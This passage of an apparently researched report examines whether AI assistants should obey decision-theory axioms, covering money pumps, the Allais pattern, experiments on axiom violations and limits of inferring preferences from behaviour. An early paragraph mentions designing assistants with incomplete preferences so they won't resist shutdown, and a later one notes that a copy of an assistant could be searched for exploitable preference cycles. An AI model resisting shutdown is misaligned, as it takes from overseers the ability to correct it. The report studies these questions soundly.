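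The agent's preferences need not even be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is invulnerable if at each step it picks its favourite plan from those that remain. The result also holds when the agent is uncertain about outcomes, unless the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent predicts its own later choices, the result holds without that exception. Remembering earlier options matters, because Petersen also shows that a similar rule without this memory can leave an agent that predicts its choices with something worse than it could have had.

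A critic in the comments on Petersen's post objected that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. Suppose the user can choose Leeds, Leeds with a $1 bonus, or Lisbon. She might take Lisbon today and Leeds with the bonus tomorrow, so she doesn't strictly prefer either. If she were indifferent between those two, she would have to prefer Lisbon to plain Leeds, but she doesn't.

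The critic answered that for controlling an AI system, what matters is what it does after choosing its plan. Some researchers want to design assistants with incomplete preferences so that they won't resist being shut down. Petersen and the critic never fully resolved their disagreement, partly because Petersen's proofs concern which plans the agent finds acceptable, while the critic wanted a guarantee about behaviour. The proofs still hold on the narrower question of exploitation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Thornley, Petersen and others to argue that maximising expected utility is not necessary for rational agency.

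### Independence

The dispute over independence starts with the investor's pattern of choices. Allais's original gambles were in francs and had larger prizes than hers. The usual dollar version offers one choice between L1 and L2 and another between L3 and L4.

| Gamble | Chance of $5m | Chance of $1m | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| L2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| L3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
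| L4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose L1 and L4, which violates independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends these choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She accepts that a rational person has utilities for outcomes and probabilities for events, but argues that these don't determine how much weight the person should give to a small chance of doing better. In her view, that depends on the person's risk attitude, meaning how much average payoff the person would give up to avoid, or to gain, a chance of extreme outcomes.

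Buchak represents this attitude with a function r. To evaluate a gamble, we start from the utility of its worst outcome. We then add each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that much. With outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on from worst to best:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(at least x₃)) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value, so the person is cautious. Let u($0) = 0, u($1m) = 1 and u($5m) = 2, and use r(p) = p². In L2 she has a 99% chance of at least $1m and a 10% chance of $5m, so

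REU(L2) = 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

The certain $1m in L1 is worth 1, so she takes L1. In the other pair, L3 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and L4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she takes L4. Choosing L1 and L4 is the Allais pattern. With the same utilities, an expected-utility maximiser would value L1 at 1 and L2 at 1.09, and would choose L2 and L4.

Unlike the redescriptions that appeal to regret, this account treats the prizes as only sums of money. The person's caution lies in how she combines them.

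### The coin toss

Gustafsson replies by making her choose in stages. Suppose a coin toss will give her L3 on heads and L2 on tails. After the toss, she can pay $2 to swap L3 for L4, or L2 for L1. She prefers L4 to L3 and L1 to L2, and $2 is trivial compared with these prizes, so she would pay however the coin lands.

Before the toss, though, these swaps don't improve her overall chances. With or without them, she has a 5% chance of $5m, a 50% chance of $1m and a 45% chance of nothing, but making them leaves her $2 poorer. So when somebody offers to cancel both swaps for $1 before the toss, she accepts. She has then paid $1 for chances she could have had for free, and is $1 worse off whatever happens.

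She can't blame her caution for this, because she pays when comparing options with the same chances but different amounts of money. Buchak accepts a principle at least as strong as the one Gustafsson needs for that step. The remaining dispute is whether the woman could simply plan to refuse both swaps and then do so.

Resolute choice means following a plan that one would otherwise want to abandon. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave the classic defence of it, and contributors to AI alignment forums discuss an informal version called updatelessness. A resolute person would refuse to swap L3 for L4 after heads, although she prefers L4, because refusing was part of the best plan before the toss, so she would pay nothing.

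Gustafsson argues that sticking to the plan is much less attractive once somebody explains how it is supposed to work. If the agent still prefers L4 when she refuses it, she acts against everything she now cares about. She might reply that she is better off than if she had never made the plan. He answers that this was a good reason before the toss, but after heads the alternative to keeping L3 is L4, which she prefers. If making the plan instead changes her preferences, she escapes the loss by giving up the preferences she was defending. And if she cares about sticking to plans for its own sake, he asks why she should still care once the reasons for the plan have lapsed.

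She might also bind herself so that she can't make the swaps. Gustafsson objects that this adds an option the original problem didn't include at the start, and that an exploiter could price it too high to be worth taking. This is a good reply if the question is whether her preferences are rational. It matters less to a designer, because an assistant can be a cheap way to bind oneself. She can tell her assistant before the toss to refuse both swaps, and it will have no trouble doing so.

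But she may well change her mind after the toss and ask the assistant to swap. It must then either disobey her or let her lose the $2. Resolute choice requires more of an agent than Thornley's rule, which only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open. A resolute agent sometimes has to take an option that it (or its user) likes less at the time. The money-pump argument is therefore harder to escape for the Allais pattern than for gaps.

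### Transitivity

Cyclic preferences have fewer defenders. Thornley's rule assumes that strict preferences are transitive, Petersen rules out cycles containing a strict preference, and Buchak's formula gives every gamble a number, so the preferences it produces are always transitive. The argument against the holidaymaker also needs the fewest assumptions, since it doesn't rely on completeness or any principle about gambles. Resolute choice would still save her dollar, but she would have to turn down Amsterdam at the last step even though she prefers it to Cardiff.

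Mongin (2012) emphasises in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that a money pump for cycles doesn't establish the whole axiom, because preferences can fail to be transitive in other ways. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't distinguish one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but she can distinguish one from three and prefers three. She is indifferent between neighbouring cups, so transitivity would require her to be indifferent between one lump and three. Her preferences contain no strict cycle, so the agency's three offers wouldn't work on her.

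Gustafsson extends the argument by offering her gambles on which of three events occurs.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

In event 1, the first gamble gives her a cup she prefers to the second gamble's, and in the other events it gives her one just as good, so it seems she should prefer the first gamble. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the second to the third, and the third to the first. These preferences form a strict cycle, and she can lose money like the holidaymaker.

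The step from cups to gambles assumes that she should prefer one gamble to another if it is never worse and sometimes better. She might reject this assumption, because if the three events are equally likely, all three gambles give her the same chance of each cup, and she may see no reason to prefer any of them. But most people find the assumption at least as obvious as transitivity.

Some philosophers and economists reject transitivity. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that even "better than" is not transitive. They imagine a series of painful experiences, each slightly milder than the last but much longer. Each step seems to make things worse, yet the mild ache at the end, however long it lasts, seems better than the agony at the start. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden defend a theory of regret in which an option's value depends on what the person turned down for it, so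 cyclic preferences can be rational.

These arguments challenge the step from the lost dollar to the conclusion that the holidaymaker's preferences were mistaken, but they don't prevent the agency from taking her money. If each of her comparisons is correct, the loss may be an unfortunate consequence of getting them right, as someone may lose money by keeping a promise. An assistant could then agree that nothing is wrong with her preferences and still refuse some of the trades that follow from them.

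### What coherence costs

Even if an ideal agent would obey the axioms, one with limited time and computing power may do better by breaking them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many everyday decisions are too hard to solve optimally, and cite work by the economist Modibo Camara as part of their evidence. A trip that involves thirty yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible combinations, and if the value of each decision depends on the others, an assistant may miss the best combination by making them one at a time. For some utility functions, no known method is guaranteed to find the best combination in a reasonable time as the number of decisions grows.

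Camara studies people whose choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility and are tractable to compute. He shows that they must behave as if they were splitting the problem into parts and solving each separately. This works well when the parts don't affect one another, but badly when they do, as when a late flight makes a hotel booking useless. He also shows that somebody with limited computing power can be objectively better off using shortcuts that violate the axioms. A faster assistant could handle larger problems than its user, but it will run into the same difficulty as the number of interacting decisions increases.

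The philosopher Adam Bales raises the possibility that an advanced AI might have to give up more to become an expected-utility maximiser than it would gain by avoiding exploitation. An agent that rarely meets an exploiter gains little from being immune to all of them. It may give up less by noticing when it is about to pay for something it already has. People seem to do this. Gustafsson cites an empirical finding that they don't let themselves be money-pumped repeatedly. He regards this as support for his view, since people who revise their preferences to escape have learned the lesson.

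Competition offers some protection too. The economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv showed that, under certain conditions, competitive markets protect consumers with non-standard preferences from trades that only drain their wealth. If one agency charges the holidaymaker $1 to leave her alone, a rival can offer to do so for 50 cents, and competition drives the fee towards zero. A monopolist faces no such pressure, and if an assistant does all its trading on one platform, that platform may be able to exploit it as a monopolist could. Anyone with access to a copy of the assistant could also easily search it for cycles and use any they find against many users at once.

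### Do the norms apply to language models?

So far, this report has assumed that an assistant is the kind of thing that can be irrational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues question this in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024, revised November 2025). They distinguish being irrational from being arational. Someone with contradictory beliefs fails to meet the standards of rationality, but those standards don't apply to a toaster.

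Hofweber and colleagues write about belief. They grant for the sake of argument that a language model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. A belief, unlike something merely imagined, is defective if it is false. But the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are good or bad according to how well they help it predict. If people often write something false, a model that predicts the falsehood is working correctly. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model doesn't generally have beliefs. Its training text is also full of contradictions, so there is no reason to demand that the model be consistent.

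Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states can acquire the function of being true. They may then count as beliefs, and it becomes reasonable to demand that they be consistent, because true beliefs can't contradict each other. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text chosen for its accuracy might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the problem that raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

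They also propose measuring how strongly a model believes a claim by asking it whether the claim is true, then dividing the total probability it gives to all the ways of saying yes by the total for yes and no together. If yes gets 60%, no gets 20% and the rest goes to evasive answers, the model's degree of belief is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the model gives yes and no 30% each when asked about the opposite claim, its degree of belief in that claim is 0.5. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.25. By these numbers, $0.75 is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and $0.50 is fair for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. Anyone who buys both spends $1.25 and gets back $1. This is a Dutch book, and researchers have tested language models for this kind of incoherence.

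Hofweber and colleagues leave desires and intentions for later work, and their argument doesn't easily extend to preferences. Beliefs should be consistent because they are meant to describe one consistent world. It is much less clear that preferences are meant to describe anything. Developers train a model on comparisons from many people who disagree, so there may be no single consistent ranking to learn. A designer can still require an assistant's trades to be coherent, for the simpler reason that the user pays for them.

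## Are a person's violations mistakes, or part of what they want?

Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice includes a version of independence, once violated independence. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais showed him a pair of decisions like L1 against L2 and L3 against L4, and Savage made the common choices, L1 and L4. Later he wrote the gambles out as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, like the investor's, and saw that the options in each decision differed only on the same eleven tickets. L1 and L3 paid the smaller prize on all eleven, while L2 and L4 paid five times as much on ten and nothing on one. He then preferred the smaller prize on all eleven, so he switched from L4 to L3.

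He wrote in 1954 that "in reversing my preference" he had "corrected an error." He granted that in one sense preferences can't be in error, because they are entirely subjective. Someone else could look at the same eleven tickets, prefer the ten chances of the bigger prize, and give up L1 instead.

If a user's violations are mistakes, an assistant that copies them gives her something she doesn't want, but if they are part of what she wants, correcting them goes against her preferences. Since the 1960s, experimenters have tried to find out which is true by showing people their own violations and letting them choose again.

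### Arguing with people who break the axiom

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's decisions with imaginary money. Those who violated independence then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When they all chose again, violating independence was still the most common pattern. Slovic and Tversky did not ask anyone to endorse independence as a general rule, so their result applies only to these decisions.

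A later replication tested 147 people with real money. Sixty of them broke the axiom at first and 61 broke it after reading the arguments, but many people switched. Of the 60 violators, 32 obeyed the axiom after reading Savage's argument, while 33 of the 87 people who had obeyed it broke it after reading Allais's. An assistant that explained only one of the arguments could therefore change many users' choices in whichever direction its designer preferred.

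### Asking people which rules they want

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) count a violation as a mistake if the person would not stand by it once she understood the axiom and what her choices implied. They tested 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, in three stages.

In the first stage, participants saw six axioms as rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to have a choice determined by the rule or to choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. Between 82% and 90% chose to follow the rule, depending on which rule it was. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who takes A over B and B over C gets C instead of A. Only about 11% accepted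 the reversed rules.

In the second stage, participants made 33 decisions between gambles, picked because people tend to break the axioms in them. They broke the rules they had selected about as often as the ones they had turned down (30% of the time versus 24%), and the difference could easily be chance.

In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they wanted and the gambles they had chosen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

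| Rule | In words | Wanted the rule | Changed their gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you take A from A, B and C, take A from A and B | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you take A over B and B over C, take A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | If you take A over B once, always do | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
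| Branch independence | Changing a part that two gambles share doesn't change your choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing the same gamble into both options doesn't change your choice | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given sum | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | About 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the few remaining conflicts, people changed both, or changed their gambles and still broke the rule.)

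The investor's Allais pattern violates branch independence, because her two decisions differ only in the tickets that both options share. The user who took the certain $3,000 violates independence, because her second decision is the first one mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. People in conflicts like hers most often kept both the rule and their choices of gambles. The results for branch independence appear more favorable to the axiom, but they come from 22 conflicts over a single question.

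When people did resolve a conflict, they sided with the axiom 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the reversed rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, but they don't claim this about violations in general. They suspect that tiredness explains some of the unresolved conflicts. Participants left 31% of the first conflicts they saw for an axiom unresolved and 40% of the last. That difference could be chance, but in a version that charged participants $1 to make their own choice, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Whether or not tiredness is the cause, an assistant can't follow both instructions from a user who wants the rule but keeps a choice that breaks it.

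### What a change of mind shows

Nielsen and Rehbeck's own follow-up weakens the case that people who break independence are making a mistake. They gave 500 people online a shorter version of the experiment that covered only independence and its reverse. Participants changed their gambles to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its reverse. It is hard to see why anyone would want the reversed rule on reflection, so some of these people were probably following whatever rule they were shown.

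The follow-up also included a test of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. People with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their gambles as to drop the axiom, while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If people changed their gambles because they had thought harder, we would expect the high scorers to favor changing their gambles more than the low scorers did.

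Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data and compared each axiom with its reverse. Participants corrected their gambles significantly more often for the axiom than for its reverse in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who said they wanted the axiom and broke it corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for the reverse. This supports the original finding, but 51% of participants also said they wanted the reverse, so saying yes to an axiom online is weak evidence of wanting it.

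Bayle and colleagues suggest that people violate independence because they reject the axiom, as Slovic and Tversky's participants seemed to. They also suggest that rules about mixtures of gambles may be too complicated for people to notice when they have broken them. If a user rejects the axiom, her assistant should leave her choices alone, but if she hasn't noticed the violation, a clearer explanation might change her mind. The laboratory data can't show which explanation is right. For branch independence, the comparison with the reversed rule is based on only eight conflicts.

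The reversed rules may also have distorted the results by making the real ones look good. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) therefore left them out of their study, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They also called the rules "choice assistants", showed people all their choices under a rule together, and let everyone revise, including people who had rejected the rule. Among 237 participants in Bonn, 83% wanted dominance and 68% wanted transitivity, but only 54% wanted consistency and 40% branch independence.

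Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person in the end endorses the rule and obeys it, and intentional if she in the end does not endorse the rule and still breaks it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional, with 91% for branch independence and 45% for dominance. These shares fell to 63% and 13% when they counted only people who had endorsed the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, so much of the disagreement between the two experiments comes from which people they counted.

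But "intentional" may be too strong a word. A participant who agrees with a rule but trusts herself to follow it has little reason to hand her choice over, so turning a rule down doesn't mean she disagrees with it. More than half of the participants also behaved in a way that fit neither description on at least one axiom.

The way gambles were displayed also affected whether people broke dominance. In one question, both gambles offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first added a 42% chance of €9 and the second a 38% chance of €9. The first is better by any normal standard. However, Herweg and colleagues showed participants which outcomes went together, and in one of the four possible events the first gamble paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who dreads the regret of that outcome has a reason to take the second. With displays like this, 52% of participants broke dominance at least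 once. None of another 112 people did when they saw only a list of prizes and chances. Any assistant that presents options to its user has to choose a display, and that choice may create or remove her violations.

People tend to become more consistent when they see their choices side by side. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider. On average, the new answers fitted almost all the axioms better. But the setting may affect a revised choice too. Nielsen and Rehbeck trust the revised choice more because the person has strictly more information the second time. That is a good reason if nothing else has changed, but in their experiment the person has also just read that a rule she endorsed would have chosen differently.

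### Judging welfare from choices that conflict

Economists face a similar problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off, because those people may not choose consistently. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that economists should rely on people's choices only as far as those choices agree. Under their rule, option x is better for someone than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available, no matter how the decision is presented, including which option is the default.

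Suppose the investor's employer lets her save 3% or 6% of her salary for retirement, and she keeps whichever rate is the default on the form. She then chooses each rate when the other is available. So neither rate is better under the rule, and an economist who follows it can't say which default would serve her better.

A large enough bonus lets the rule rank the two savings rates. Suppose that when the form starts at 3%, she would switch to 6% for any bonus above $200, and when it starts at 6%, she would switch to 3% for any bonus above $150. Then saving 6% with a $250 bonus is better for her than saving 3% with none, because she would choose it from either form. Saving 3% with a $200 bonus is likewise better than saving 6% with none. The rule can't rank the options only when the bonus is at most $200 for saving 6%, or at most $150 for saving 3%, because her choice then depends on the default.

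The rule also gives partial answers about the holidaymaker. Suppose she always books Cardiff when all three cities are available. She never takes Bangkok when she could have Cardiff, or Amsterdam when she could have Bangkok, so the rule ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. But it doesn't rank Amsterdam against Cardiff, because she takes Amsterdam when those are the only two options and Cardiff when all three are available. The rankings can have gaps like this, but they can't form a cycle. If they did, she would never pick any of the options in the cycle when all of them were available, and she has to pick something.

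The Allais pattern isn't a problem for the rule. If the investor always takes the certain $2,400 in her first decision and the 33% chance of $2,500 in her second, the rule supports both choices, because it compares only the options and doesn't require one utility function to explain every choice. Savage is a harder case. He first chose L4 over L3 and later chose L3 over L4, so the rule can't rank the two unless the economist discards one of his answers.

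Bernheim and Rangel allow this if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If the investor thought the starting rate on the form was her employer's advice, for instance, an economist might disregard what she did with it. But learning this requires more than watching which rate she ends up with. (Whether an assistant can detect errors from behaviour alone is a further problem.)

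### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would choose if she made no errors. They fit a psychological model to her choices, decide which parts of the model represent error, and treat the rest as her true preferences. In a 2016 critique, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification.

The person with Buchak's risk attitude squares her probabilities and chooses L1 and L4. An economist who treats the squaring as an error will remove it, keep her utilities, and conclude that she really wants L2 and L4. Savage began with the same choices but changed the second instead, ending with L1 and L3. Both corrections satisfy independence. Buchak would make no correction, because she thinks the caution is part of what the person wants.

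Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that purification assumes each person contains a rational agent with coherent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Psychologists explain choices by processes such as attention and memory, without assuming such an agent. A purifier might answer that the agent is only a way to describe what someone would choose with perfect reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden test this answer by imagining a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They then suppose he has unlimited information, attention, reasoning power and self-control. He now knows everything about cake and fruit, but what he feels like eating may still depend on what he sees first. This need not involve any mistake in his reasoning, so removing his mistakes may not leave him with one stable preference.

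This objection doesn't apply to every correction. If the investor misreads 3% as 30%, we can explain her mistake without assuming an inner agent, because she will recognise it as soon as someone points it out. The experiments suggest that many people see their violations of transitivity in a similar way. The objection is strongest when a person understands what she has done and sees nothing wrong with it. To correct her, an economist has to rely on a theory of rational choice that she may not accept.

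### Protecting opportunity

In work that includes his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that what matters is a person's opportunity to get whatever she might want and is willing to pay for. He would look at this instead of judging her welfare by her preferences. A set of options that includes everything in another set and something more gives her more opportunity, whatever she would pick from it. This comparison doesn't require her preferences to be coherent. Sugden has in mind someone who accepts all her choices as her own, including those she later reverses.

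For the investor's pension, this means letting her choose either rate and making it easy to switch. The theory has more trouble with the holidaymaker who pays $150 to end up where she started. She could have refused any of the swaps, so in terms of her opportunities, nothing has gone wrong. Another difficulty is that the present-biased user might today want the assistant to remove her option to take $100 on day 30, which would reduce her opportunities on that day. Sugden doubts that people want to restrict themselves as often as economists suppose. Some sets of options also can't be ranked. A pension that offers 3% or 6% gives neither more nor less opportunity than one that offers 3% or 10%, because neither set contains the other.

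An assistant that handled the investor's money would act differently under each approach.

| Approach | Her pension rate, which depends on the default | Her two gambles, which form the Allais pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Copy her choices | Leave the form at whichever rate it starts with | Repeat both choices |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Treat both rates as acceptable, unless a large enough bonus favours one | Repeat both choices |
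| Recover the inner agent's preferences | Estimate the rate she would choose without the pull of the default, and set it | Change one choice, depending on which part of her behaviour counts as error |
| Protect opportunity | Show her both rates, carry out her choice and let her switch later | Offer her both options each time and carry out her choice |

Sugden's approach is the least helpful when the investor asks the assistant to decide for her. Keeping both pension rates open doesn't settle which one the assistant should enter on the form. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't either, but it can exclude some bad options. If a third fund copied one of the others but charged a higher fee, and she never chose it when the cheaper one was available, the assistant could rule it out.

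## Can an assistant tell a mistake from a preference by watching behaviour?

Suppose the investor turns down a 3% pension contribution because she has misread it as 30%. An assistant with only a record of her choices can't distinguish her from someone who read the form correctly and thought 3% was too much. To tell the two apart, it needs a theory of how people get from what they want to what they do, which the record doesn't provide.

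### Cake seven times in ten

The usual theory is Boltzmann rationality, the model of noisy choice in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × EU). For someone choosing between cake and fruit, it implies

P(cake) / P(fruit) = exp(β × [u(cake) − u(fruit)])

If she takes cake 7 times in 10, the left side is 7/3. The natural logarithm of 7/3 is about 0.85, so β times the utility gap must be about 0.85. Her choices don't determine the two factors separately. The gap could be 0.85 with β at 1. It could also be 8.5 with β at 0.1, in which case she cares ten times as much about getting cake but chooses so erratically that she still takes fruit three times in ten. Or the gap could be −0.85 with β at −1, in which case she prefers fruit but tends to pick the option she likes less.

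An assistant ordering her dessert would choose cake whether the gap is 0.85 or 8.5. The size of the gap matters only if the assistant has to weigh the cake against something else, such as a delivery fee, and doesn't know whether she is equally erratic with money. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves in general that a designer who assumes the wrong β can still recover the right ordering, as long as the rest of the model is correct. But if β is negative, the assistant should order fruit. Designers exclude negative values by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. That assumption is usually sensible, but no number of observed dessert choices could confirm it.

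With β above zero, the noisy-choice model counts whatever a person chooses most often as what she likes best. This goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The model may predict her behaviour very well and still get her values wrong. It also implies that adding a third dessert leaves the odds of cake against fruit at 7 to 3. It therefore can't describe Sen's guest, who switches from the small slice of cake to the middle-sized one when a larger slice is added.

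Assuming that people choose perfectly would be worse. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that inferences based on perfect choice tolerate no error in the model of behaviour, while those based on noisy choice tolerate many kinds. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the practice of inferring a person's goals from her actions.)

### Any behaviour fits any preference

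*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem with the minus sign is much more general. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation by how much she wants it. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, and it includes all her biases as well as her good reasoning. They suppose that the assistant already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her.

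Even then, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces any given behaviour, because the planner could ignore the scores and output that behaviour regardless. Suppose someone always eats cake at parties and fruit at home. Here are five explanations.

| What she wants | How she plans | What an assistant should order |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit everywhere | Chooses well at home but gives in to temptation at parties | Fruit everywhere |
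| Cake everywhere | Reverses all her scores, then plans as in the row above | Cake everywhere |
| Nothing in particular | Eats cake at parties and fruit at home, whatever the scores | Anything |
| 1 point for cake at parties or fruit at home, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the highest score | Cake at parties, fruit at home |
| −1 point for cake at parties or fruit at home, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score | Fruit at parties, cake at home |

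Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three kinds of explanation degenerate because anyone can construct them for any behaviour without learning anything about the person. The explanation in which she gets a point for whatever she does closely resembles the utility function that makes any system look coherent.

An assistant that can't rule out any reward function can't do much to limit its worst-case loss, meaning how far its result could fall short of the best possible one. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any choice could produce under any reward function.

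### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They show that the degenerate explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the cake-eater's behaviour has 10,000 lines. We could turn a program for any planner and reward function that fit her into one that reproduces her behaviour by adding a line or two to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than 10,000 lines. But each degenerate explanation needs only a few lines more than the 10,000-line program. For example, the reward function could give 1 point to any action that matches the program's output, and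 the planner could choose the action with the most points.

The sensible explanation also has a reversed version that is nearly as simple, because reversing the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs. An assistant therefore can't work out whether she wants fruit or cake by searching for the simplest explanation.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stood for the sensible explanation, but they would have to know which explanation that was. It also doesn't help to penalise slower programs, or to require only the planner or only the reward function to be simple. Each degenerate explanation already has one part that is about as simple as possible.

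Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, as Slovic and Tversky's participants did. Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible explanation is about as simple as the degenerate ones, an assistant that looks for the simplest explanation still has no reason to prefer the sensible one to the degenerate ones or to the reverse of the sensible one.

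Researchers who settle on one model of the planner have a milder problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that with the noisy-choice model fixed, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. Roughly, a bonus for arriving somewhere makes no difference if an equal penalty for leaving cancels it. Unlike the explanations in the table, which imply opposite actions, these reward functions all imply the same actions while the person's circumstances stay the same, so the ambiguity is mostly harmless.

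Beliefs add another ambiguity. If the investor buys a risky fund, she may like risk or may think the fund is safe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result that researchers can't recover both preferences and beliefs from behaviour without further restrictions. They can learn about one by assuming the other. For instance, if they assume that a serving player wants to win the game, they can estimate his beliefs from his choices.

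### Where the missing assumption could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it can't derive all of them from observation. They compare this to Hume's point that we can't deduce what ought to be from what is. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone.

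An assistant might try to examine how a person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. These goals are opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call. If we could see that she was calculating from the cards and not from Bob's manner, we would know which goal she had. But we would first have to work out which processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

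Another proposal is to let the person decide what counts as a mistake. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a forum post about AI control, suggests that an assistant start from the person's revealed preferences and correct only for influences she disowns, such as a prejudice she would rather not have. This is close to Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition of a mistake and has a similar weakness, since an assistant can influence what she disowns by how it asks. The post suggests relying on data the assistant couldn't have affected, such as her behaviour over the past year. But to learn from that data which influences she disowns, the assistant must still assume something about when her words and actions express what she endorses.

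A designer could also assume that people's errors come from limited time and computing power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour this because it restricts the errors a model can attribute to someone. A person who reliably chose the worst option would need as much computing power as one who reliably chose the best, so limited resources wouldn't explain her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version in which biases were efficient shortcuts in the environment where humans evolved. They object that this version wrongly treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

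### Modelling particular biases

The most direct approach is to build known biases into the model. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. People who discount this way can reverse their plans, as the present-biased user does.

Evans and colleagues simulated someone walking through a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. If she sets out for the café but goes into a donut shop on the way, she may have wanted the café until the donuts were close enough to tempt her. If she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop, she may have foreseen the temptation. Their program uses her route to calculate the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels.

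In one test, the walker ended up at the donut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59, only slightly better than even, that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The 0.59 rises if the researchers assume in advance that very noisy choices are less likely, but three walks are too few to test that assumption.

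They also asked 120 people to explain the walker's routes. The participants rated explanations involving giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Since the participants had already seen evidence that she liked the café, this mainly supports the idea that people share assumptions about temptation.

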